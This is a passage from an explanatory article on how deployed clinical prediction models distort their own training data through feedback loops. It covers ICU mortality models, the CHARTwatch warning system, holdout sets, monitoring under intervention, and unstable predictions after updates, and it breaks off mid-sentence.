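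### Why AUROC can miss the damage

A chart can show each patient as a point, with breathing rate on one axis and blood lactate on the other. Logistic regression draws a straight line across the chart and flags everyone on one side. Predicted risk rises with distance beyond the line. The retraining loop labels flagged survivors as deaths in the training data, so the refitted line shifts to flag more survivors. Its angle hardly changes, because the patients newly labelled as deaths lie in the direction that the model already associated with dying.

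If the line moves without turning, every patient's distance from it changes by the same amount, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. The false positive rate, which is the share of survivors beyond the line, rises. Adam and colleagues show this with artificial two-dimensional data and report that calibration also got worse.

More flexible models do not protect the AUROC in this way. A random forest can draw a small boundary around a few mislabelled patients, which changes how they rank relative to other patients, and the forest's AUROC fell in the first comparison. The researchers could see this only because they had kept the true outcomes. A hospital has only the recorded outcomes, and the AUROC measured against those will probably improve, as it does in the table.

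AUROC can even rise without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and now wants to treat fewer. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

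In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast tumours survive six months when everyone is treated, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 20 of those with fast tumours survive six months, so 20 people die earlier than they needed to. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because the model's two groups now differ more in survival.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out when a rising AUROC is good news. If a hospital used to treat nobody and starts treating the patients with the best predicted outcomes, a rise means that the treatment helped. If it used to treat everybody, the same rise means harm. (Their proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature.) The performance figures alone cannot settle the matter, so somebody has to know what the treatment policy was before the model arrived. That is a good reason to involve a clinician,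 although the hospital could write the answer into its monitoring software once and would not need to ask again at every update.

### How much trust matters

In the 2020 simulations, false positives rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues varied this trust from 50% to 100% and gave the simulated doctors false positive rates of 1% to 20%. The doctors' error rate made little difference. The model's error rate and how often the doctors followed the model mattered more.

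The hand calculation suggests why moderate doubt is so effective. With retraining on new patients only and a target of 20%, the false positive rate eventually levels off at

0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × γ).

This is 33% at half trust, 56% at 80% trust, 71% at 90% trust and 100% at full trust, so the danger rises fastest as doctors approach automatic obedience. A strict protocol can make even sceptical doctors follow the model automatically. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model then predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would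 not find out.

Real trust changes over time, so the researchers also tested a version in which trust equalled one minus the model's latest false positive rate, and doctors relied less on a model as it got worse. This restrained the loop for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but failed for random forests. To keep the false positive rate at 20% on all the data so far, the software had to raise the forest's threshold quickly. The forest then made fewer false alarms on the original training patients. The researchers were using those patients to set trust, so trust went up.

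Even the successful version gave the doctors an advantage, because they knew the model's error rate on clean data. On a ward, they would instead see that the patients the model flagged usually died. After a few months of apparently correct warnings, a reasonable doctor would probably trust the model more.

### The 2022 follow-up

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the same team tested which design choices strengthen the loop. They again used the Boston patients, this time predicting death within 48 hours, and added two datasets on income and credit risk. For most tests they assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the label. They tried five models, from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers.

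The choice of threshold strongly affected the results. Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. On the Boston data, this threshold gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% false positive rate performed slightly worse at first but better on average after 2002. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend simulating several rounds of updates before choosing a threshold.

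Letting doctors correct false alarms worked even better than raising the threshold. A model with a 20% false positive rate and half of its false alarms corrected deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections, even though errors initially changed about the same number of labels in both cases. Raising the threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas the simulated corrections were random and so also removed some of the most confident errors. Real doctors probably overrule borderline predictions more readily than confident ones, in which case their corrections would help less.

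Complex models deteriorated more. With a 20% false positive rate, the four-layer network got worse much faster than logistic regression, although it performed better with clean labels and enough data. At a 10% rate, the difference between models was unclear. Standard methods for keeping a network from fitting noise helped considerably.

The team updated models after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 cases. Update frequency made no significant difference when they kept all earlier data, but more frequent updates did more damage when they kept only the latest 5,000 cases. A review committee that slows updating would therefore reduce this risk for a hospital that discards its old data, but would do little for one that keeps it.

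### Repairing the labels

The number of contaminated labels is easy to estimate if every false alarm is recorded as a death. Adam and colleagues multiply the number of recorded survivors by γ/(1 − γ), where γ now stands for the false positive rate. In the hand example, 720 × 0.2/0.8 gives the correct answer, 180. Identifying which labels are contaminated is much harder. The team tried three methods, including one that checks whether the model improves when a case is left out of training. On the credit data, none found the altered labels better than chance.

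The most effective remedy was to drop every patient the model flagged and retrain on the rest. In the 2020 study, its results came closest to those of a perfect correction that removed only the false labels. In the hand example, it would discard 240 patients, including 60 of the 100 who would have died anyway, and leave a group with a mortality of about 5%. The model would then learn nothing new from retraining about the patients it scores as highest risk. During an epidemic of a new disease, these may be the patients the update was meant for. Adam and colleagues note that dropping flagged patients improved AUROC on these data even without a feedback loop, so the method may do less well elsewhere.

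A cheaper remedy, Hausman rescaling, changes the calculation during training and keeps all the patients. It replaces each predicted risk with

0.2 + 0.8 × risk,

where 0.2 is the false positive rate. If the true risk is 10%, the formula gives 28%, the recorded mortality at full trust, so a model fitted this way can recover the 10%. The correction assumes that every survivor is equally likely to get a false label, whereas the loop affects only those whom the model already rates as high risk. It helped on the Boston data and less on the income data. Adam and colleagues recommend it anyway because it costs so little. A third method, which gives less weight to suspicious cases, did better than rescaling but needs a set of clean labels for comparison. It also slowed learning when there was no contamination.

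### How realistic the loop is

Adam and colleagues call their work a worst-case analysis, and its least realistic assumption is that every trusted false alarm ends in death. In a real hospital, a false alarm leads to a death only if the doctors follow it and the change in treatment kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

The first step is often less drastic than withdrawing treatment. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* describes a trial at the Mayo Clinic in which an algorithm's flag led to a review by a palliative care specialist. Palliative care can also help people who are not about to die. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* describes a model that predicts death within a year. Many of its false positives were patients with a terminal illness who could have benefited from a referral.

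The evidence on the second step comes from doctors' predictions about unconscious patients. *Burying our mistakes* reports that up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after such a decision and thought that 913 of them (63.8%) had had some chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, and many of the 913 would no doubt have died anyway. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that some patients at one hospital stayed on treatment despite poor test results, and that none of them made an unexpected late recovery. That hospital usually waited at least seven days before deciding, so its predictions may have been better than most.

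These studies make self-fulfilling predictions plausible, but they do not measure how often a model's false alarm causes a death. The true figure is surely well below 100%. If doctors follow half of the false alarms, and one in five of those patients dies as a result, the hand example gives 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Retraining adds little to this harm. Even when the model is retrained on new data only, the false positive rate levels off at about 22%, which means fewer than two further deaths per 1,000.

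Almost all of the harm in this milder case comes from how doctors use the predictions, and it would continue even if the hospital never retrained the model. Requiring human review before updates would barely reduce it. Rules on what doctors may do with a prediction, such as a compulsory second opinion before they withdraw treatment, would help far more.

### What a reviewer could notice

The full-trust loop would nearly triple mortality, which would be obvious without a committee. The milder version would raise it from 10% to 11.8%. The Boston data average about 1,300 stays a year, and at that size chance alone can move annual mortality by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so one bad year would be weak evidence of a problem.

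Between these extremes, a reviewer can look for the loop in results that appear to have improved. Adam and colleagues propose testing whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged rises after deployment, as it does from 60% to 86% in the hand example. With 1,000 training patients, their test needed 20 new patients to detect the loop when the initial false positive rate was 20%, and 440 when it was 5%. With 100 training patients and an initial rate of 20%, it needed 30 new patients, and by then the false positive rate had already reached 46%. Software can run this test, but it cannot distinguish the loop from a real improvement in the model. An acceptance test that checks only for a decline would accept the contaminated update.

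The number of alerts is another clue, and it does not depend on outcomes. In the first round by hand, with new data only, the share of patients flagged rises from 24% to at least 38%. A simple counter would catch this increase. A reviewer would then have to find out whether the unit was admitting sicker patients or the threshold had dropped.

Reading charts can show how many flagged patients died after a decision to limit treatment and whether the doctors mentioned the model's prediction, but not which patients would otherwise have lived. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors and family withdraw treatment because his prognosis is poor. If the prognosis was wrong, his death removes the evidence that he could have recovered. A committee with his complete records would be no more able than the software to detect the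 mistake.

Asking doctors afterwards does not solve this, since the prediction may already have influenced their opinion. Adam and colleagues suggest recording doctors' judgement before and after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients, and excluding unreliable cases from retraining. The usual trial before deployment cannot reveal the loop, because no doctor sees the model's predictions during it.

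### Patients whose care the model did not affect

Measuring the real false positive rate requires outcomes that the model did not influence. Records from before deployment qualify, but they get older every year, and a model can look better on old patients while it gets worse on new ones, as the random forests show. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to keep collecting new outcomes. The hospital chooses some patients at random and does not show their doctors the model's predictions, and developers then retrain the model on this group alone. Patients who had a prediction but received no extra treatment are not a substitute, because the prediction may be the reason they received none.

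The group should be only as large as needed to train a good model, since its members miss any benefit from the predictions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss grows with the number of patients to the power of two thirds, so eight times as many patients lead to only four times the loss. A model that stays biased adds to the loss with every patient it is used for.

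In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) consider the objection that withholding predictions from a hold-out set of patients deprives them of useful information without their consent. They compare selecting patients at random, choosing whole hospitals and asking for volunteers. Asking for volunteers solves the consent problem, but volunteers are unlikely to resemble other patients, and many people in intensive care are unable to volunteer. Chislett and colleagues assume that an accurate prediction helps the patient. If false alarms lead doctors to give up too early, the patients without predictions are safer.

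A holdout group in one intensive care unit would be small. Withholding predictions from a tenth of the Boston patients would give about 117 survivors a year, enough to estimate a 20% false positive rate to within about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 36%, but not a rise to 22%. Software could make the comparison automatically every year, but somebody would have to set up the group before the first update, because nobody could recreate it from the records later.

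## The CHARTwatch warning system: successful alerts that change the training data

The false alarms in the intensive care simulations added deaths to the record, whereas a correct alert can keep deaths out of it. If the alert prompts treatment and the patient stays well, the record contains a high-risk patient with no bad outcome, and a model retrained on that record learns that such patients are safe. The team behind CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, faced this problem when deciding whether to retrain it. The system has been fully running since October 2020, so any recent data would include patients whose care it had changed.

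### What an alert sets in motion

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for the hospital's 78-bed general internal medicine ward, which has about 4,000 admissions a year. The team fitted the model to admissions from 2011 to 2019, using age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. One part of the model scores each six-hour window of a patient's stay, and a logistic regression then combines the latest score with its change from earlier windows. The software sorts patients into high, medium and low risk every hour. Doctors had asked for a ratio of about two false alerts to each correct one.

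When a patient's score is high-risk, the system messages the patient's doctors and the charge nurse on their phones, and staff should then check vital signs every four hours. Charge nurses also get a list twice a day and try to assign more experienced nurses to the patients at highest risk. The palliative care team gets a daily list of new high-risk patients and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help. The system sends only 2.6 alerts a day on average, but it changes care in several ways. Some of these changes, such as the choice of nurse, would be hard to connect to a patient's outcome later.

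People have already done some of the maintenance that automatic retraining is meant to do. While the software was running silently before launch, the hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test, and the team rescaled the new values to match the old ones. The team also removed medications and nurses' notes from the inputs because the database connections were unreliable, and the model performed just as well without them. Since launch, a committee has reviewed the model's performance, first weekly and then monthly. Pou-Prom and colleagues warn that retraining could make the model worse, because the alerts are meant to prevent the outcomes it would learn from.

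### Whether the alerts prevent deaths

CHARTwatch's alerts contaminate labels only if they change what happens to patients, so the size of the problem depends on how well the system works. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared patients admitted before June 2020 with patients admitted after the launch. Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. In *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the hospital network Unity Health Toronto announced this as a 26% reduction.

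The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to none. The study was not randomised, and the pandemic overlapped both periods. After using other medical wards without alerts to adjust for general changes over time, Verma and colleagues estimated a 21% reduction, with an interval from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. Five of the researchers had declared shares in a health AI company, Signal 1, in 2022. CHARTwatch probably prevents some deaths, but nobody knows how many, so the amount of contamination in the training data is also uncertain.

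### How a prevented event becomes a false alarm

Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 patients would deteriorate without alerts. The model flags 700 of them (70%), along with 1,400 patients who would have stayed well. That is two false alerts for each correct one, the ratio the doctors asked for. If 10% of the correct alerts prevent a deterioration, the record will contain 70 fewer deteriorations, and if 50% do, it will contain 350 fewer. Researchers call this percentage the effective intervention rate.

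| | None averted | 10% averted | 50% averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deteriorations | 1,000 | 930 | 650 |
| … after an alert | 700 | 630 | 350 |
| … without an alert | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Apparent false alarms | 1,400 | 1,470 | 1,750 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 70% | 68% | 54% |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 33% | 30% | 17% |
| Recorded AUROC (alert or no alert) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

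The model makes the same predictions in all three columns. It looks worst where it has helped the most patients.

The effect on a retrained model depends on which patients' events the alerts avert. If the alerts avert half of the events among flagged patients, spread evenly, the recorded risk of those patients falls from 33% to 17%. That is still ten times the 1.7% risk of everyone else, so the retrained model would rank the two groups correctly. But it would underestimate the risk of flagged patients, and an unchanged threshold would produce fewer alerts.

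The danger is greater when the alerts help some patients more than others. Suppose half of the flagged patients have infections that respond to early antibiotics, and the other half have conditions that the ward cannot halt. If the alerts avert all 350 events in the first half and none in the second, they still avert 50% of events overall, but the record now contains 1,050 flagged patients with infections, none of whom deteriorated. A model retrained on this record could score such patients as safer than patients who never had an alert.

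An acceptance test on recent records would favour this update, because in those records the deployed model needed 2,100 alerts to catch 350 deteriorations and the update catches the same 350 with 1,050. But after its release, 350 patients with infections would deteriorate without a warning. A clinician who looked at the patients about to lose their alerts might notice that most had started antibiotics soon after their last alert. Testing the update on records from before October 2020 would expose the mistake more reliably, as long as those patients still resembled current ones.

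*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies this process as an outcome feedback loop and notes that its effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. Unlike the intensive care loop, this loop partly corrects itself. Once patients with infections stop getting alerts, their deteriorations appear in the record again and the model can learn from them at the next retraining, but those patients will have gone without a warning.

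CHARTwatch could also contaminate its labels by adding events that would not otherwise have happened. For training, the team counted transfers to intensive care and palliative care as deteriorations, and an alert can lead to either. If a false alarm prompts a cautious transfer to intensive care, the alarm will count as a correct prediction. Restoring the averted events to the data would not remove these extra ones.

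### One hundred alerts

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, examined 100 consecutive alerts to find out how much contamination CHARTwatch causes. The researchers surveyed clinicians at the time and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next, such as ordering tests or starting treatment. An alert presumably makes the most difference when clinicians agree with it but had not expected it, since those who already expected trouble would probably have acted anyway and those who disagreed may have done nothing.

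The team then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and judged 10% the closest to what it had observed. For CHARTwatch, contamination changed the AUROC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the changes added up over time. If five retrainings each lowered the AUROC by the full 2%, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.69. That is an upper limit, but all five candidates would pass a test that compared each one only with the version before it and allowed a 2% loss.

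The 10% estimate is uncertain. If about 30 of the 100 alerts were correct, the estimate is based on three patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 27%. Even for those three, reviewers cannot prove from a chart that the patient would have deteriorated without the alert. The mortality study suggests the true rate could be higher. Among patients with alerts, 7.1% died after the launch, compared with 10.3% of similar patients before it, an adjusted reduction of 31%. That result is also compatible with no effect, and deaths are only part of what the model predicts. But at a rate of 30%, 210 deteriorations in the example would be missing from the record instead of 70.

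### Dropping the patients who stayed well

In their poster, Colacci and colleagues also test removing from the training data every patient who had an alert but no event, and conclude that this may help. In the 10% column of the table, this would remove the 70 patients whose deterioration an alert had averted, but also the 1,400 patients whose alerts were false alarms, or 20 for every averted event. Only the 630 flagged patients who deteriorated would remain. A model retrained on these data would learn that patients like them always deteriorate, although only a third do.

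A check of the average predicted risk could easily miss this bias. The remaining data would contain 930 deteriorations among 18,530 patients, or 5.0%, the same rate as without alerts, so the average would look right even though the predicted risks for flagged patients were three times too high. The new model also could not learn from the old model's false alarms, because the remedy removes those patients from the data. Its ranking of patients might still be good, so the remedy is safer if someone then recalibrates the model and resets the threshold on cleaner data.

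Dropping all flagged patients, as Adam and colleagues did in the intensive care simulations, avoids this exaggeration but also loses the 630 recorded deteriorations. Pou-Prom and colleagues mention another option, proxy labels, which would mark some high-risk patients as positive even though they had no event. A proxy that the alert does not influence is hard to find. If the team used urgent treatment as the proxy, for example, a false alarm that led a doctor to start antibiotics would count as a deterioration.

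### When one model changes another's data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, found much larger losses than the CHARTwatch team. Their preprint, later published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, in New York and Boston. In the first of three scenarios, software split the Boston records into ten periods and, after each period, retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care, with the alert threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, a single retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity (the share of survivors not flagged) from 44% to 27%. The losses mostly levelled off after one or two retrainings.

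These effects are surprisingly large for so few changed labels. A 5% rate removes only 45 of every 1,000 deaths from the record. A 50% rate removes ten times as many but did comparatively little further damage. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% with no effect on care, 48% at a 5% rate and 41% at 50%.

A second assumption may explain this. In these simulations, doctors also neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as low risk, and the record shows those patients as deaths. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, neglect would add about four deaths, while successful alerts at a 5% rate would remove four or five. Deaths among low-risk patients reduce specificity especially sharply, because the software must lower its threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths, and it then flags many survivors. The baseline model had no influence on care, so it presumably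 caused no neglect. If so, a good part of the loss at 5% comes from neglect rather than successful alerts, which would help to explain why the CHARTwatch team found so little damage at 10%.

Vaid and colleagues also tried removing patients from the training data if staff had acted on a prediction, and giving the model an extra input recording that they had. Neither remedy fully restored performance, and models tended to rely too much on the extra input. Both remedies also need a log of what staff did after each prediction, which most hospitals would have to create. Without a log, any flagged patient's outcome might reflect how staff responded to the alert. CHARTwatch sends about 950 alerts a year, so it would be feasible to ask doctors what they did after each one, although their answers would not show what would have happened without the alert.

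In the second scenario, a model that predicts kidney injury contaminates the training data for a model that predicts death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death it would have caused. The New York training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. At a 5% rate, the kidney model removed 18 deaths from the record, and the specificity of the new mortality model fell from 63% to 58%. At 50%, it removed 185 deaths, and specificity fell to 54%. The AUROC dropped by no more than 0.03.

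A reviewer who looks only at the mortality model's own history could miss this, since that model may never have influenced a patient's care. Somebody has to know that a kidney model was running in the same hospital and which deaths it could have prevented. A hospital committee that oversees all the models might know this, and a well-kept register might record it, but an acceptance test designed for one model would not reveal it.

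The third scenario involves no retraining. Two models score the same patient, a doctor acts on one prediction, and the patient's condition changes enough to make the other prediction out of date. When doctors acted on 10% of predictions, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became out of date. At 75%, the figures were 5,841 and 6,962. Vaid and colleagues propose issuing new predictions whenever a patient's treatment changes.

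### A working model that seems to decay

Retraining automatically when performance drops could make matters worse. Suppose a hospital's software retrains CHARTwatch whenever its positive predictive value falls clearly below 33%. If the alerts avert half of the events, the value drops to 17%, and about a month of alerts would be enough to trigger retraining. The software would then retrain a sound model on records that lack the events its alerts averted. If the alerts avert only 10% of events, the value drops to 30%, and it would take about a year to distinguish that drop from chance.

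CHARTwatch's actual figures are hard to interpret for this reason. Between silent testing in early 2020 and the first 19 months of use, the AUROC for death or transfer to intensive care fell from 0.786 to 0.759. This could mean the model was decaying or the alerts were working. But when the team also counted transfers to palliative care and to a small unit for sicker patients, the AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.768. The positive predictive value moved in the opposite direction each time, rising from 17% to 26% on the narrower outcome and falling from 31% to 27% on the wider one. Silent testing also took place during the first wave of COVID-19, when the ward had different patients. Whether an automatic trigger retrained the model would have depended on the outcome and measure it used.

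Counting deteriorations among patients without an alert is an easy way to distinguish successful alerts from a worsening model. In the table, this count stays at 300 no matter how many events the alerts prevent. If the model were getting worse at ranking patients, it would miss more deteriorations and the count would rise. CHARTwatch's committee already tracks outcomes by risk group, so it could monitor this count. The check is imperfect because alerts can also affect patients without one, for example if the most experienced nurses all go to the high-risk patients.

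### Monitoring the patients who were not treated

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops a more formal version of this check. The method monitors only patients who received standard care, with no extra treatment. AUROC would be misleading in this group, because most untreated patients are low-risk and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes. Calibration is more robust, because about 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event, however many similar patients the doctors have treated. The software plots the running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions on a control chart.

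The method needs one of two assumptions. The first, conditional exchangeability, means that among patients with the same predicted risk (and, optionally, other recorded facts in common), the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. A doctor breaks this assumption by treating one of two patients with equal scores because that patient looks grey and sweaty. The second, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to choose the sicker patients as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. If untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% have always had an actual rate of 15%, a rise to 22% still reveals a change of seven points. But if doctors notice that the model is failing and start to rely more on their own judgement, the bias changes too. In a simulation where this happened at the same time as the drift, the power to detect the drift fell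 by 30%.

Excessive trust can also delay an alarm. If doctors treat almost everyone with a high score and the risk has changed only for those patients, hardly any untreated patients are left in the group that needs monitoring. CHARTwatch has this problem because its care pathway applies to every patient with an alert. By early 2022, staff were following the schedule of vital sign checks for 74% of alerted patients. The others did not get the full pathway, but they are unlikely to be a random sample.

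Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using patient records from San Francisco. When the model was left unchanged, the alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered who was having surgery, and the virus itself may have affected patients' health. The researchers say a quality team should investigate the cause before deciding what to do.

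In another test, a version of the model retrained itself after every ten patients. Its AUROC rose from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and its calibration did not set off an alarm. This supports automatic updating with an independent monitor, though an AUROC of 0.63 is still weak. The software used 40% of the patients for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring, because using the same patients for both would undermine the statistical guarantee. On a small ward, that split would slow both tasks.

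*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, compares six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. The procedures differ in what they monitor and in whether doctors choose who gets the appointment or it is assigned at random. The paper's predictive values include negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are not readmitted.

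| What the software monitors | Assumptions if doctors decide | Assumptions if chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Positivity |
| Predictive values within chosen groups | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Positivity |
| Overconfident predictions within chosen groups | Conditional exchangeability | None |

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of either option. The procedures in the top two rows need it because they weight patients to make up for those who are missing. If only one in ten high-risk patients goes without an appointment, each of those patients counts ten times, but if all of them get appointments, there is nobody to weight. This becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate, because doctors have more reason to follow it. When doctors decide, these procedures also need a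 preliminary period in which the hospital learns how doctors choose.

In simulations, monitoring the uncorrected predictive values was the fastest method when risk changed for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Checking for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods, and it worked about as well when doctors made the decisions as when the decisions were randomised. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice for the readmission model because it needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary period. However, it is harder to interpret, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

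It may be acceptable to assign follow-up appointments at random, but not treatment for patients who are about to deteriorate. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) suggests using the control groups from hospitals' treatment trials, and reweighting the data from treated patients so that they are useful too. The CHARTwatch evaluation was not randomised, so it had no such control group. However, the comparison wards operated without alerts, and the team could run the model there without showing anyone the scores. This would provide outcomes that CHARTwatch had not influenced, though the patients on those wards had different illnesses from patients on the general ward.

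## Diabetes and emergency department models: updates that change which patients are flagged

An update can harm patients even when every label in its training data is correct. Two versions of a model can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about individuals, so a patient can lose an alert without any change in their condition. Researchers call a changed prediction a flip. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that an update can improve overall performance and still flip individual predictions unpredictably.

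Many flips are welcome, because an update is supposed to correct mistakes. The harmful ones, known as negative flips, change a correct prediction to a wrong one. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports that eliminating negative flips is infeasible, even between successive passes through the data while training a single model.

### Flips caused by chance

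Retraining can flip predictions even if the data stay the same. A neural network starts from random weights and processes patients in random order, so training it twice on the same records produces two different models. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained each model ten times on the same Stanford hospital records. The models predicted emergency admissions in the next 30 days, so that a care manager could contact the patients at highest risk.

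The ranking of patients by predicted risk varied between runs, although overall accuracy hardly changed. The reported rank correlations suggest that two runs of the network that predicted diabetes admissions ordered roughly 20% of patient pairs differently, compared with about 5% for logistic regression. These admissions were very rare, which probably made the network less stable. For emergency admissions of all kinds, the figures were about 3% for the network and 2% for logistic regression. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the network figure to 1%.

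Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted several models 100 times each, on simulated data and on data from heart attack patients. For each patient, they counted the pairs of refits that disagreed about whether to flag that patient. If 30 of the 100 refits flag a patient, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or 42%. Logistic regression gave more stable predictions than neural networks of similar accuracy. For the networks, randomness in training alone changed predictions about as much as using a new sample of training patients did. The instability mattered most near the decision threshold, where a small change in predicted risk can change whether a patient is flagged.

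A reviewer who got a list of every flip would therefore see many borderline patients, for whom either prediction is defensible. Choosing a steadier type of model, or averaging several networks, would deal with these flips better than asking a person to review each one. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable, but the model would still be an arbitrary pick from many equally good ones.

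### Four ways to update a diabetes model

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied what happens to individual patients when new data arrive. They used four public US datasets with about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They used a logistic regression model to identify high-risk weeks, defined as those with more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

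The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date and put each participant in only one batch. They then compared leaving the first model unchanged with retraining it on the latest batch, on all earlier data, or on a random subset of all earlier data about as large as one batch. The last four columns of the table give the sensitivity gap, the percentage-point difference between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model flagged. AUROC varies slightly because the team ran a separate analysis for each pair of groups.

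| Training data | AUROC | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only (no update) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All earlier data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on the latest batch barely improved AUROC. The random subset had about as many patients but did better, so its advantage must have come from covering a longer period rather than from more data. None of the models was good, and even the best had sensitivity gaps of 12 points or more.

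Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their figures only partly support this. Compared with the other two updates, the latest-batch model had larger gaps for age, education and income but the smallest gap for sex. Compared with the model that was not updated, it had a larger gap only for age. A hospital that refused all updates to protect disadvantaged groups would have kept the largest gap in the table, 25 points between children of more and less educated caregivers.

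### Whose predictions were unstable

The team measured stability by the flip rate, the share of predictions that change from one model version to the next, which ranged from 0% to 7%. They also measured self-consistency, the probability that two models fitted to different random samples of the same training data agree about a patient. This is one minus the disagreement rate that Miller and Blume use. It is 1 if the models always agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. The team counted a value below 0.75 at any update as low, which means that at least about 15% of the models disagree with the majority.

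The next table shows the percentage of people in each group with frequent flips (more than 20% of their predictions) and with low self-consistency.

| Groups compared | Frequent flips | Low self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Older / younger | 4.2 / 1.3 | 11.5 / 9.7 |
| Female / male | 5.2 / 4.2 | 12.9 / 9.7 |
| Lower / higher household income | 5.4 / 3.6 | 16.9 / 13.2 |
| Less / more educated caregiver | 5.1 / 4.4 | 9.1 / 8.9 |

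In all eight comparisons, predictions were less stable for older participants, girls and young women, and children from poorer or less educated households. But the differences are small. With 496 people split between two groups, one percentage point is two or three people. The article's text also gives the average share with low self-consistency as 31.9%, nearly twice the highest figure in its table, so the true share is unclear.

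The low flip rates may not carry over to other updates. In the study, pairs of models that performed almost equally well disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. Replacing one of these models with another could change the predictions for many more patients without any visible change in accuracy.

Bilionis and colleagues also tried withholding predictions for patients who were unlike anyone in the training data and leaving those cases to clinicians. This generally made the remaining predictions more stable and accurate. However, 8.4% of children from lower-income households lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of children from higher-income households. Whether the more stable predictions justify this disparity depends partly on how much attention clinicians give to the cases left to them.

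### Comparing two versions pair by pair

Counting flips requires a threshold, but staff often use a model to rank patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore compare pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. Their measure is

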